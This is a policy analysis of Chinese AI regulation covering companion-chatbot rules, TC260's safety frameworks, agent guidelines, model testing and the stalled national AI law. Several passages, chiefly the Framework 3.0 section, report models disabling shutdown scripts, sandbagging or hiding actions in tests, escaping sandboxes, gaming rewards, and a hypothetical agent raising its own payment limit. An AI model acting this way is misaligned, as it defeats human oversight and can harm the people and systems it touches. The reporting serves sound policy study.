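The change on training data helped companies most. Existing standards let them train on users' conversations unless the user opts out, and the draft would have required each user to opt in. The final text keeps that requirement only for sensitive personal information, such as health details. This helps companies with general chatbots a great deal, but it helps those with companion apps less, because their users constantly discuss their health and private lives and the company has to separate those passages from the rest.

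The draft would have required providers to tell the authorities when they discovered a major safety risk, but the final version dropped this duty. By contrast, when the CAC finalized rules in 2023, it added a duty to report illegal content that had not been in the draft. Chinese regulators evidently don't always prefer more reporting, even on safety.

The CAC removed a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan from the generative AI rules but added one of the same size to the companion rules. It set a higher fine of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan for violations that harm someone's life or health. As in 2023, an order to stop the service is the heavier penalty.

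The draft already had provisions on training data, ethics review, security assessments and app stores. The final text develops some of them, and Geopolitechs mentions all four topics in describing a deeper shift from reacting to individual users in trouble towards governing whole systems, but the changes hardly amount to a new philosophy. The final text also drops a phrase about preventing "abuse and loss of control" from the draft's Article 3. No duty depended on those words, and in a rule about companion apps they probably meant a technology getting out of hand in the ordinary sense, so the deletion is weak evidence of official views on runaway AI.

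### Did anyone predict the outcome?

In February 2026, six weeks before the final text, Singer and Sheehan called the consent requirement for training data a "prime candidate" for softening or removal. They also thought it unlikely that the CAC would apply such strict requirements to every chatbot in China. They were right about both. They reasoned that officials knew how much the data clause would burden Chinese AI companies, and that the CAC had spent three years making compliance easier. They also pointed out how hard it would be for human staff to take over conversations, and the final text dropped that requirement too. AI Safety in China had also expected the CAC to drop requirements that companies could not meet at scale.

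The forecast is better evidence for the pattern than any comparison made afterwards, because it could have been wrong. The forecasters asked whether a clause would be very expensive or unworkable for a competitive industry, and that test also sorts most of the 2023 changes correctly.

Their article did not anticipate the ban on virtual partners for minors, and a forecaster working only from the 2023 case would have missed the new fines as well. The ban is less surprising given China's long record of limiting children's video games and phone use, which the same article describes. Complying also costs little for any company that doesn't offer virtual partners to minors. So far, forecasters have been better at predicting what regulators will remove than what they will add.

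### Slow drafts and missing ones

Other rules close to AI took far longer than the six in the table. The CAC published a draft on facial recognition in August 2023 and issued the final rules with the Ministry of Public Security in March 2025, 19 months later. It published draft regulations on network data security, which affect how companies collect training data, in November 2021, and the State Council issued the final version in September 2024, nearly three years later. Adding facial recognition to the table would raise the median from 150 to 174 days and almost double the maximum. The result therefore depends a good deal on which rules are counted as AI rules.

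Leaving out unfinished drafts biases the figures further. When Han Kun's lawyers surveyed the field in April 2026, the CAC was consulting on rules for digital virtual humans (computer-generated characters such as synthetic presenters). A table like this one can record the time from draft to final text only after the final text is issued, so it never includes drafts that are never finalized.

The size of the bias depends on how many drafts fail, which we can't tell from the finished rules. Suppose regulators also abandoned four drafts, besides the six that became rules. Half of the completed rules took 126 days or less, but only three of the ten drafts would have become rules in that time. The median wait for all ten would be 263 days, halfway between the two slowest completed rules, instead of 150. This still leaves out proposals that a ministry's legal office shelved before the public saw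 them. The table can help estimate how long a frontier rule would take once a draft is out, but not whether there will be a draft.

The six rules also amount to fewer than six independent tests. Five came from a single agency, the CAC, and Sheehan found that the algorithm and deep synthesis rules went through the bureaucracy almost together, apparently under the same CAC bureau. Sheehan infers which bureau led a draft from the address for comments. By that method, the Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau led the generative AI rules, while the CAC's notice on the companion draft directs comments to the Bureau of Network Management Technology. The two fastest rules therefore seem to have come from different bureaus, which suggests that the speed is probably not particular to one bureau.

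The intervals are more reliable than the directions because anyone can check a date, while classifying a change takes judgement. Another reader could split the companion rules into ten changes or twenty and get a different total. Only four of the six rules have a direction: one became mostly softer, one mostly harder, one slightly harder, and one moved both ways. With so few cases, a forecaster who expects the next draft to be softer overall is relying mainly on what happened in 2023. Forecasters can more safely expect the CAC to cut unworkable duties, without making a general assumption about the rest.

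## What has China already written about frontier risks?

TC260, the standards committee, dropped a brief clause on frontier risks from the draft national standard, and four months later it published the first AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework is voluntary and covers much the same risks, and TC260 has revised it every September since. The timing fits the idea that the drafters moved frontier risks to a document that didn't need criteria for passing or failing, though no official has confirmed this.

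Other agencies, a state think tank and the companies have also written about these risks. None of the main documents appears to create a penalty.

| Date | Document | Issued by | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | TC260 | None |
| December 2024 | AI safety pledge | 17 companies | Voluntary |
| January 2025 | Draft AI safety standards system | TC260 | None; a plan for standards |
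| September 2025 | Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre | None |
| November 2025 | AI safety report | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | None |
| November 2025 | Arms control white paper | State Council Information Office | None; a statement of policy |
| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | CAC, jointly with others | Guidance |
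| September 2026 | Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | TC260 | None, but regulators may measure companies against it |

### Who writes the frameworks, and for whom?

The CAC guided all three versions, and its technical bodies did much of the drafting. The computer emergency response centre organised the work on Framework 2.0, whose acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei. For Framework 3.0, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 brought in the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's data and technical support centre, research institutes and companies. The frameworks are therefore better evidence of what the CAC's advisers think than of what the industry ministry or the security services think.

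As translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC's notice describes Framework 2.0 as a TC260 technical document. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed by state television for *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), agreed that Framework 3.0 is not mandatory law but compared it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company. That could matter during filing, when officials test a model themselves and can withhold acceptance.

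A forecaster needs to know whether the frameworks are mainly diplomacy or a plan for domestic rules. The stated purpose of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) is to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal, and each version has an official English text. But in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) think the main audience is domestic. They point out that the CAC released Framework 2.0 at its own Cybersecurity Week rather than at the United Nations a week later, and that technical standards had followed the first version.

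Their example of such standards is the labelling of AI-generated content, which is weaker evidence than it looks. The CAC published its draft labelling rules on 14 September 2024, five days after Framework 1.0, so work on them must have begun before the framework came out. The companion chatbot rules, which followed Framework 2.0, are a better example, although an American lawsuit had already drawn attention to the problem with such chatbots.

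### From a distant possibility to reported incidents

Framework 1.0 divided risks into inherent risks, which come from flaws in the technology, and application risks, which come from its use. It listed loss of control among the ethical risks of using AI, alongside challenges to the traditional social order. In that passage, as summarised in AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), TC260 could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

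Framework 2.0 introduced a third group of risks, derivative risks to society such as challenges to employment, as Wen explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). TC260 also added to its description of loss of control that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before it began to gather resources. It added "trusted application, preventing loss of control" as a governance principle and put human control first in an appendix on trustworthy AI. The appendix calls for a control system at critical stages so that humans "retain the final decision-making authority".

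The proposed remedies for extreme situations were circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it crosses a set limit, and "one-click control", which lets an operator stop it by hand. Both depend on the system responding to the stop command.

A year later TC260 reported that some models hadn't. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes a box on unexpected autonomous behaviour, which it bases on industry reports without naming any model. It describes models that

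- kept working after a user told them to shut down, by altering or disabling the shutdown script;
- recognised that they were in a test and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better assessment;
- broke out of an isolated test environment to improve their scores and got into real systems outside.

TC260 listed this behaviour as an inherent risk, alongside hallucination, and escape from human control as a derivative risk. The behaviour is a fault that developers can look for in current models, while escape from human control is a possible future for society.

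AsiaOne reports two incidents from the summer of 2026 that resemble the break-outs in the box. In July, OpenAI agents that had escaped their restrictions intruded on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a testing sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute, so Chinese officials could no longer treat the problem as purely American.

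The second behaviour on TC260's list, recognising a test and behaving better in it than in ordinary use, can make China's existing checks less reliable. Filing relies on companies and officials asking a model questions and counting the bad answers. If the model behaves this way, even a perfect score is weak evidence of how it will act after release. TC260 acknowledged that such behaviour challenges the effectiveness of safety evaluations.

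In the preface to Framework 3.0, TC260 wrote that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models and algorithms learn and improve themselves recursively, and that the speed and direction of progress might exceed human foresight and control. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, cites this warning as a sign that Beijing acknowledges the danger. In that passage, however, TC260 calls only for attention and vigilance. Recursive improvement would also happen largely inside a developer's own laboratory, which the Interim Measures exempt.

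Framework 3.0's opening principles make innovation the first priority and risk prevention the starting point and goal of governance, so they don't put safety above growth. Both commitments are vague enough that an official could cite either one for or against a strict rule. The same paragraph also calls for research into shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks.

### Biological and chemical weapons

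Framework 1.0 mentioned that AI could help malicious actors obtain knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons. Framework 2.0 was much more specific. It warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and of extremists obtaining that knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while writing an answer. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern models inevitably absorb knowledge with both peaceful and military uses during training.

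One proposed countermeasure is to keep sensitive material on such weapons out of the training data. This would limit what a model learns in training, but the model could still retrieve a paper on nerve agents and explain it unless the developer also restricts what it may look up or answer.

The arms control white paper of 27 November 2025 carries more political weight because the central government issued it directly. It describes the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent". AI Safety in China believes this was the first central government document to make the point explicitly. The white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber matters don't mention risks from AI. China had recently co-hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, so the drafters may have singled out chemicals more to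 publicize that event than to rank chemical risks above biological ones.

Biology has received more attention from scholars. In an academic essay that the same newsletter summarises, Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, warned that fine-tuned models with their safeguards removed could make it easier to acquire and reconstruct dangerous biological materials. The CAC, China's AI regulator, has since flagged the risks of loss of control and of AI combined with biology, according to the headline of a brief that AI Safety in China published on 10 September 2026.

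Five days later, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry how China assessed the risk that someone might use AI to make biological weapons. According to Yicai, the spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that China took all inherent and derivative risks seriously, and cited the new Framework 3.0 as evidence. He did not mention biology, so foreign governments could not learn from his answer which biological capabilities worry Beijing or how it would test for them.

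### Cyberattacks and open-weight models

Framework 3.0 is more concrete about cyberattacks. TC260 warned that people can now launch complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, and that defences built on fixed rules and known samples may fail structurally. It also described a danger that combines misuse with loss of control, in which an agent with a legitimate task may break the rules to complete it, form the intention to attack unprompted, and cause a large incident with no warning.

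Powerful officials are also concerned about cyber risk. On 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released Framework 3.0, state security minister Chen Yixin wrote in a government outlet that advanced American models could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. He was writing about foreign models, and it's easier to get a ministry to act against a foreign threat than against domestic companies. But a test of whether a model can break into a power grid would work equally well on a Chinese model.

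Open weights complicate efforts to address frontier risks because many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights and the government has generally supported this. Sheehan and Singer describe Framework 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. In it, TC260 warned that flaws in a base model spread to everything built on it, and that open weights would make it easier for criminals to train malicious models. TC260 proposed stronger assessment of such flaws, a remedy Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Stronger assessment would help an honest company that inherits a flaw, but it would not stop a criminal who wants a harmful model.

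In Framework 3.0, TC260 said more directly that users may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that a developer can't send a repair to every copy. The committee also criticised closed models because outsiders can't easily audit their safety rules. That criticism has some merit. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, to analyse the July intrusion after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. For a frontier rule, though, the irreversibility of an open release matters more, because the CAC can order a company to suspend a chatbot but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

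### The May 2026 guidelines on agents

An AI agent carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs or moving money. Framework 3.0 gives agents their own category of risk, which covers stolen identities, excessive permissions, faulty planning, tampered tools and corrupted memory. Its appendix on managing agent risk takes up nine of the 48 pages of the Chinese text. The CAC and other agencies had already addressed agents in joint guidelines four months earlier.

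According to AsiaOne, the guidelines call for developers to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour, and for users to keep the final say over agents' autonomous decisions. They list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities.

Suppose the Hangzhou company sells an agent that pays a shop's suppliers. The agent finds an administrator's password in an old email and uses it to raise its own payment limit. To discover this, the company needs a record of what the agent did and an alarm for unusual permissions. Intervening means pausing the agent, and blocking means cancelling the password and the pending payments. Recovery means restoring the old limit and getting back any money already sent, which may be impossible. These duties are sensible, but recovery depends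 heavily on how quickly the company discovers the problem.

The user's final say is harder to put into practice. The shopkeeper can approve each of ten payments a day, but with ten thousand will either approve them unread or set a rule for the agent to apply. Someone therefore has to decide which actions need a human's approval. Giving users the final say also doesn't protect against users who want to do harm, because an agent that carries out a criminal's instructions still gives its user the final say.

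AsiaOne writes that the guidelines "require" these things, and some commentary treats them as enforceable from 15 July 2026. This is probably a confusion with the rules on human-like interaction, which took effect on that date. The CAC issued the two documents about a month apart. Guidelines rank below departmental rules and carry no penalties of their own. Officials could still punish a company whose agent broke into someone's network, but only under the Cybersecurity Law or another binding text.

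The guidelines still matter because the CAC could copy the duty to detect and block into a future rule, or TC260 could write tests for it. TC260 has published a 90-page report on agent safety that identifies 11 threats. AI Safety in China found that it mainly covers everyday failures such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, although the proposed limits on an agent's autonomy suggest some worry about loss of human control.

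### Plans for standards and for emergencies

TC260 began planning standards for frontier risks soon after Framework 1.0. In January 2025 it released a draft AI Safety Standards System, which lists existing standards and those still to be written. AI Safety in China (2025) noted that frontier risks had entered the committee's plans. Ten days after Framework 2.0 appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. It has since set up an AI safety working group.

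The grading standard could matter because it would determine which systems should get the strictest treatment. Framework 2.0 proposed grading systems by how intelligent they are, what people use them for, and on what scale. A very capable model that only a developer's own researchers use would score high on intelligence and low on scale. If TC260 averaged the three factors, such a model might rank below a popular shopping assistant. If a high intelligence score alone were enough for the strictest treatment, the standard would cover frontier models that the Interim Measures leave out.

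Official texts also cover emergency response. Guidelines on responding to incidents in generative AI services, which AI Safety in China covered in late 2025, set out procedures but mention frontier risks only briefly. Framework 3.0 calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, in wording very close to that of Xi Jinping's speech two months earlier. Incident procedures are useful only if someone notices the incident, and when a model misbehaves during training, its developer may be the only one able to notice.

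A November 2025 report from an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, went further by proposing international protocols for suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of models once someone identifies a catastrophic risk. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the report. The official accounts of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI, and AI Safety in China concluded that experts, not political leaders, were driving the discussion there.

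### Who tests Chinese models for frontier risks?

CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, has done the most substantial published testing by a state body. In November 2025 it released results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without changes. When testers asked models to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes, the models resisted only 53.7 percent of the time.

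These results are poor by the CAC's standards for political content, which require a model to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse. The two tests aren't directly comparable, since CAICT was trying to defeat the safeguards. Still, a state institute had publicly rated Chinese models as dangerous, and the filing standard didn't require their developers to act on this.

State testers have published much less on loss of control. CAICT's safety benchmark included topics such as "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity", according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. But the May 2025 benchmark update reported only hallucination rates, as did the part of CAICT's November report that ChinAI had translated. CAICT noted that foreign evaluations emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on whether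 a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

Academic testing is more ambitious, but its results go out of date quickly. In late 2025, researchers from Shanghai AI Lab, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested seven frontier models on PACEbench, a set of realistic hacking tasks. No model got past real defences such as web application firewalls, and the researchers concluded that current models posed no significant threat in practice. By September 2026, TC260 was writing about models that had broken out of test environments and into real systems.

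Concordia AI, the consultancy behind AI Safety in China, runs the most regular public checks. It launched the second version of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform on 19 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Its first-quarter report had found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia exists to promote AI safety, so it has a stake in drawing attention to frontier risks. A regulator could follow the trends it publishes, but its findings don't affect whether a model gets through filing.

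Some officials admit that testing is inadequate even for more ordinary risks. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technical support centre says there are urgent gaps in routine professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes the intended system as one in which companies assess themselves, third parties run checks, and regulators conduct reviews and spot checks. The generative AI rules already work roughly this way, so regulators would mainly have to add new tests to an existing procedure.

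### What companies have promised

CAICT is also central to Chinese companies' safety commitments. The best known is the pledge of December 2024, whose signatories may have had political security in mind as much as catastrophic risk. No regulator enforces the pledge, and companies' actions since signing it are more informative than the pledge itself.

By autumn 2026, several Chinese companies had begun to act on frontier risks specifically. AI Safety in China's briefs cover a staged release of Z.AI's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and DeepSeek's efforts to stop agents from gaming their training rewards. A staged release gives a company time to find problems while it can still withdraw the model, which is especially useful if it plans to publish the weights later.

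In late October 2026, *AI Safety in China* also reported curbs on the offensive cyber abilities of Moonshot's Kimi models. The filing standard doesn't require tests for these abilities. But if a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough skill and computing power can try to undo such curbs. Voluntary curbs make misuse harder, but their effect will probably shrink as other developers publish comparable models without them.

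### How seriously do officials take loss of control?

CAICT's 58-page report of November 2025 is the best evidence that loss of control ranks low. It weighs risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Severe risks that are likely and already visible in current systems get high priority. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries are less severe but common, and get medium priority. CAICT judged the harm from self-awareness and loss of control related to artificial general intelligence to be very severe, but gave these risks "medium-low priority" because it considered the harm unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

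Others see concern rising. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research institute, collects statements by Xi and other prominent figures as evidence that China wants to coordinate on the problem. Since MIRI set out to find promising statements, the collection can't show how common they are or how they compare with what the same people say about growth. AsiaOne concludes that the authorities take the possibility seriously enough to plan for it. By contrast, CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable.

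Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar and TC260 member, wrote that Framework 2.0 had brought existential risks "into policy considerations". That is probably right, but an agency can consider a risk for years without regulating it. Sheehan and Singer also see growing concern, but they think China still gives more weight to development than to risk, both in what officials say and in what they do.

Part of the disagreement comes from the Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), which covers several kinds of failure. In the weapons passage of Framework 2.0, it means that the state has lost control of dangerous knowledge. In the agent guidelines it means an operational failure, and elsewhere in Framework 3.0 it describes a single warehouse robot or vehicle going wrong. Only some passages are about people being unable to stop an advanced AI system. Counting how often the word appears would therefore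 exaggerate official concern about that danger, but TC260 almost certainly has it in mind when it describes models that resist shutdown.

CAICT and TC260 also answer to different agencies, and their documents are ten months apart. CAICT ranked loss of control medium-low largely because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. By September 2026, TC260 was describing models that disabled their own shutdown scripts and hid their abilities from testers. CAICT's method gives high priority to severe risks that current systems already display, so it would be hard to apply that method to TC260's list and rank loss of control medium-low again. CAICT could still reasonably say that none of these behaviors amounts to artificial general intelligence escaping permanently.

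## Why has a comprehensive AI law been forecast so often and not yet appeared?

TC260 and CAICT can describe frontier risks in detail, but they can't punish anyone for ignoring them. A national AI law could impose penalties and could also apply to models before their release. Observers in China and abroad have expected such a law since 2023, but by early December 2026 the government had not published a draft. This makes the law a useful test of how well people forecast Chinese AI policy.

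### The 2023 plan and the scholars' drafts

The State Council said in its 2023 legislative plan, published that June, that it was preparing to submit a draft Artificial Intelligence Law to the NPC Standing Committee, which handles most legislation between the legislature's annual sessions. It gave no submission date.

Chinese scholars often write their own drafts at this stage, and official drafters sometimes borrow from them. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, released the first such draft in August 2023. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) collected outside reactions to it. The draft's main tool was a "negative list" of AI that no one could develop or release without a government permit. The permit requirement for development could have covered models still in training, which the Interim Measures mostly don't regulate. But the draft didn't specify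 how regulators would compile the list or which capabilities belonged on it.

The CASS draft also had an article on foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses. An independent body made up mostly of outsiders would have to report on them every year. Two other articles called for human control of AI, including when it operates autonomously.

The second draft, from a group led by the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, was more detailed. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*, proposed 96 articles with special duties for "critical AI". This category included AI used in critical infrastructure, AI with a significant impact on people's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of "compute, parameters, and scale of use". The draft left the actual numbers to regulators. Companies with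 critical AI would have to

- set up a dedicated safety unit and name the person in charge;
- register the AI within seven working days of learning that regulators had classed it as critical;
- assess its risks at least once a year, themselves or through an outside body, and report to regulators;
- prepare an emergency plan and report incidents promptly.

Regulators would also carry out random tests. If critical AI caused damage, the provider would be liable unless it could prove it was not at fault. Fines for serious violations could reach 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover.

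Article 77 of the same draft comes closest to frontier regulation. It would require developers of general-purpose AI to make it safe using "value alignment" and other techniques, to assess it regularly according to its risks and capabilities, and to report the results. However, the draft defines general-purpose AI as having "broad cognitive capabilities" that people can apply in multiple fields, which describes an ordinary chatbot as well as a frontier model. The draft also doesn't require developers to test for help with weapons or for loss of control. It requires companies to obtain only the licences required by other laws or State Council regulations, so it has no equivalent of the CASS negative list.

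The exemptions could undo much of this. Article 95 excludes scientific research on AI and "free and open-source AI" from the whole law. If the Hangzhou company published the weights of its research model free of charge, the model would probably fall outside the law, however dangerous it was. If the company let only its 200 researchers use the model, it could claim the research exemption or argue that the model had too few users to count as critical. The strictest duties would apply most clearly to a closed model with many public users, which already has to go through filing.

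The CASS group made a similar choice. Ng, a researcher at Concordia AI, said in a late 2024 talk, *AI Policy in China*, that both expert drafts set special requirements for systems above a certain size and exempted open-source AI. An official bill doesn't have to include either feature, but the exemptions show that even scholars who took frontier risks seriously wanted to protect open-source development.

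### From a named law to a single clause

The State Council listed the draft law again in its 2024 plan. That July, the third plenum, a Party meeting that sets long-term strategy, called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. Ng considers this one of the strongest public signals of concern from the top leadership. But officials can build oversight systems without a comprehensive law. Around the same time, Ng reports, a senior NPC official suggested in a speech that it was better to use existing rules and local trials flexibly than to pass national legislation immediately.

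The State Council's 2025 plan no longer mentioned a draft AI law. It called instead for legislative work on the "healthy development" of AI, a goal that the government could meet by amending other laws.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has a new Article 20 on AI. *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a commentary on the article by the legal scholar Zou Xuegeng. Under the article, the state supports AI research, promotes training data and computing power, improves ethical norms, and "strengthens risk monitoring and assessment and security supervision".

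These are all tasks for the state. The article places no requirements on companies, puts no agency in charge and sets no penalty. Zou welcomes it because it writes into law the balance between development and security that earlier rules had adopted. If ministries use it as the legal basis for stricter rules, a separate AI law will become less urgent.

### What officials promised in 2026

| Date | Who | Commitment | Date for a draft |
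|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | State Council | Prepare to submit a draft AI Law | None |
| May 2024 | State Council | The same | None |
| May 2025 | State Council | Legislative work on AI's healthy development | None |
| 12 March 2026 | Justice minister | Speed up research on AI legislation | None |
| 11 May 2026 | State Council | Speed up comprehensive AI legislation | None |
| 11 May 2026 | NPC Standing Committee | Research and drafting, with review if circumstances allow | None |
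| 31 July 2026 | NDRC | Speed up the legislative process for the AI Law | None |
| 23 October 2026 | Party's cyberspace commission | Advance "basic" legislation on AI and other digital subjects | None |
| 3 November 2026 | NDRC | Speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation | None |

In these statements, officials commit to researching AI legislation, not to passing it. According to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026), Justice Minister He Rong said that China would introduce regulations on airspace management that year, but would only speed up research on AI legislation. Zhao Leji, who chairs the NPC Standing Committee, made a similar distinction. MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* reports that the legislature intended to revise the Road Traffic Safety Law and the Price Law in 2026, and to step up research on AI.

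Both plans published on 11 May went further, though to different degrees. The State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive" legislation, a stronger commitment than in 2025. The NPC Standing Committee asked the relevant bodies to speed up research and drafting, and said it would schedule a review as circumstances allowed. Its leaders had amended its plan on 20 April, more than five weeks after He's statement, but the published version still did not firmly schedule an AI bill. Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) lists social assistance, healthcare security and childcare among the subjects on which lawmakers did intend to advance bills.

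On 31 July Jiang Yi, an NDRC spokesman, referred to the AI Law by name. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報 reported in *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* that Jiang linked faster legislation to a Chinese approach to AI governance and called for better risk monitoring and a response to AI's effects on jobs. Beijing News reported that in October the Party's cyberspace commission issued a five-year plan that put AI first in a list of subjects for basic legislation. The others were the digital economy, telecommunications, cybercrime and online abuse.

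The most recent statement came from Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, at a press conference on 3 November. According to Caixin, Wang described two lines of work. One was to review China's experience in governing AI and speed up "basic, comprehensive" legislation as the main structure of its AI law. The other was to improve legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, and to set safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life of AI systems.

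The safety standards belong to the second line of work, so Wang did not say that the comprehensive law would contain them. "Whole life" ought to include training and internal use, which would be a real extension of the Interim Measures. But Wang didn't say whether the standards would be mandatory, who would write them, or whether they would cover biological weapons or loss of control, and gave no date for a draft. The Chinese term Wang used for "basic" means foundational, and is not the term for the "basic laws" that the full NPC passes.

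### How good were the forecasts?

Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, written around the start of 2024, made the most specific forecast. Citing several sources, it said that the first draft "may not materialize until late 2024". This was literally correct, since no draft appeared before then, but most readers would have taken it as an estimate of when to expect one. By December 2026, that estimate was already about two years too early.

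Other forecasters did better by being less specific. In the DigiChina forum, Jason Zhou of Concordia AI called the CASS draft the first step in a "likely lengthy and complicated process". Ng said in late 2024 that the pace was unclear and that policymakers might proceed incrementally.

| Made in | Forecast | Outcome by early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | DigiChina: a lengthy, complicated process | No official draft after more than three years | Right, but with no date |
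| Early 2024 | Asia Society: first draft possibly not until late 2024 | No official draft | Right as a minimum, wrong as an estimate |
| Early 2024 | Asia Society: CASS draft could be a key input to the law | No official text to compare | Open |
| Late 2024 | Ng: possibly an incremental approach | A clause in the Cybersecurity Law and more rules on particular uses | Right, but with no date |

None of these forecasters gave a probability, so it is impossible to measure how confident they were. A forecaster who had inferred from the official 2023 and 2024 plans that a draft had a 70 percent chance of reaching the legislature each year would have been wrong both times. The Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and what happened, would be 0.49 for each year. A perfect score is zero, and a 50 percent forecast always scores 0.25. A 10 percent forecast would have scored 0.01.

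The Asia Society's forecast missed, but it is more useful in hindsight than the vaguer "lengthy" because we can see how far off it was. "Lengthy" would have fitted a law in 2025 or in 2035, so it would have been little help to a company deciding when to prepare.

### Why did the law not come?

The simplest explanation is that people treated a plan to draft a law as a schedule for passing it. The State Council had said only that it was preparing a draft, and it does not control when the NPC Standing Committee takes up a bill. Other Chinese laws have stalled at this stage for much longer. According to DigiChina, a government office asked a CASS team to work on a personal information law, and the team produced a draft in 2005. The effort then stalled for years, and the Personal Information Protection Law took effect only in 2021, with little of the 2005 text left in it. One case doesn't establish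 a typical delay, but it gave forecasters good reason not to treat an expert draft as a sign that a bill was close.

Officials and their advisers also prefer rules they can change quickly. In a July 2026 interview with Legal Daily, the CASS legal scholar Zhi Zhenfeng described the Chinese method as regulating particular fields first and passing a unified law when the time is ripe. For Zhi, that means when lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industries use it, and how the existing rules work in practice. These conditions are sensible, but AI changes so quickly that a cautious official could say every year that they had not been met.

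Other bodies also keep filling gaps in the rules, which makes the lack of a national law easier to live with. The Supreme People's Court issued opinions on AI disputes in September 2026, covering face-swapping and voice cloning among other things. Several cities and provinces have been working on their own AI laws, and Liaowang, a Xinhua magazine, described these efforts in October as scouting the way for more forward-looking safety rules.

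DeepSeek's success is often given as a third reason, though it probably strengthened a reluctance that already existed. The company's R1 model, released in January 2025, persuaded many people in China that domestic developers could compete with American ones, and the State Council dropped the draft law from its plan four months later. A government that wants to press an advantage has a motive to avoid new burdens on its developers. But the evidence that DeepSeek influenced the decision is mostly the timing, and the NPC official whom Ng cites had already spoken against immediate legislation in 2024. Success could also have had the opposite effect, since a government that is less afraid of falling behind can impose strict rules with less risk.

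A comprehensive law would also have to specify who supervises AI, and the scholars disagreed about that. According to the Asia Society, the CASS draft proposed a state body responsible for regulating AI. Zhang and colleagues left supervision with the existing departments, under a coordinating mechanism. Either choice would be unwelcome to an agency that benefits from the present arrangement. This may have slowed the official drafting, though there is no direct evidence of it.

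### Is 2026 different?

There are good reasons to expect a comprehensive AI law. The State Council, the NDRC and the Party's cyberspace commission all called for comprehensive or basic legislation within six months. The NDRC's support is especially notable because an economic planning agency would be unlikely to ask for an AI law twice if it expected the law to hold the industry back. Its backing could also weaken the objection that legislation is premature.

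There are also more legal questions that a law could settle. A lawyer quoted in Procuratorate Daily says courts can use the Interim Measures when deciding what care a company should have taken, but not as the direct basis for ruling that training a model infringed copyright. AI agents raise similar questions about contracts and liability.

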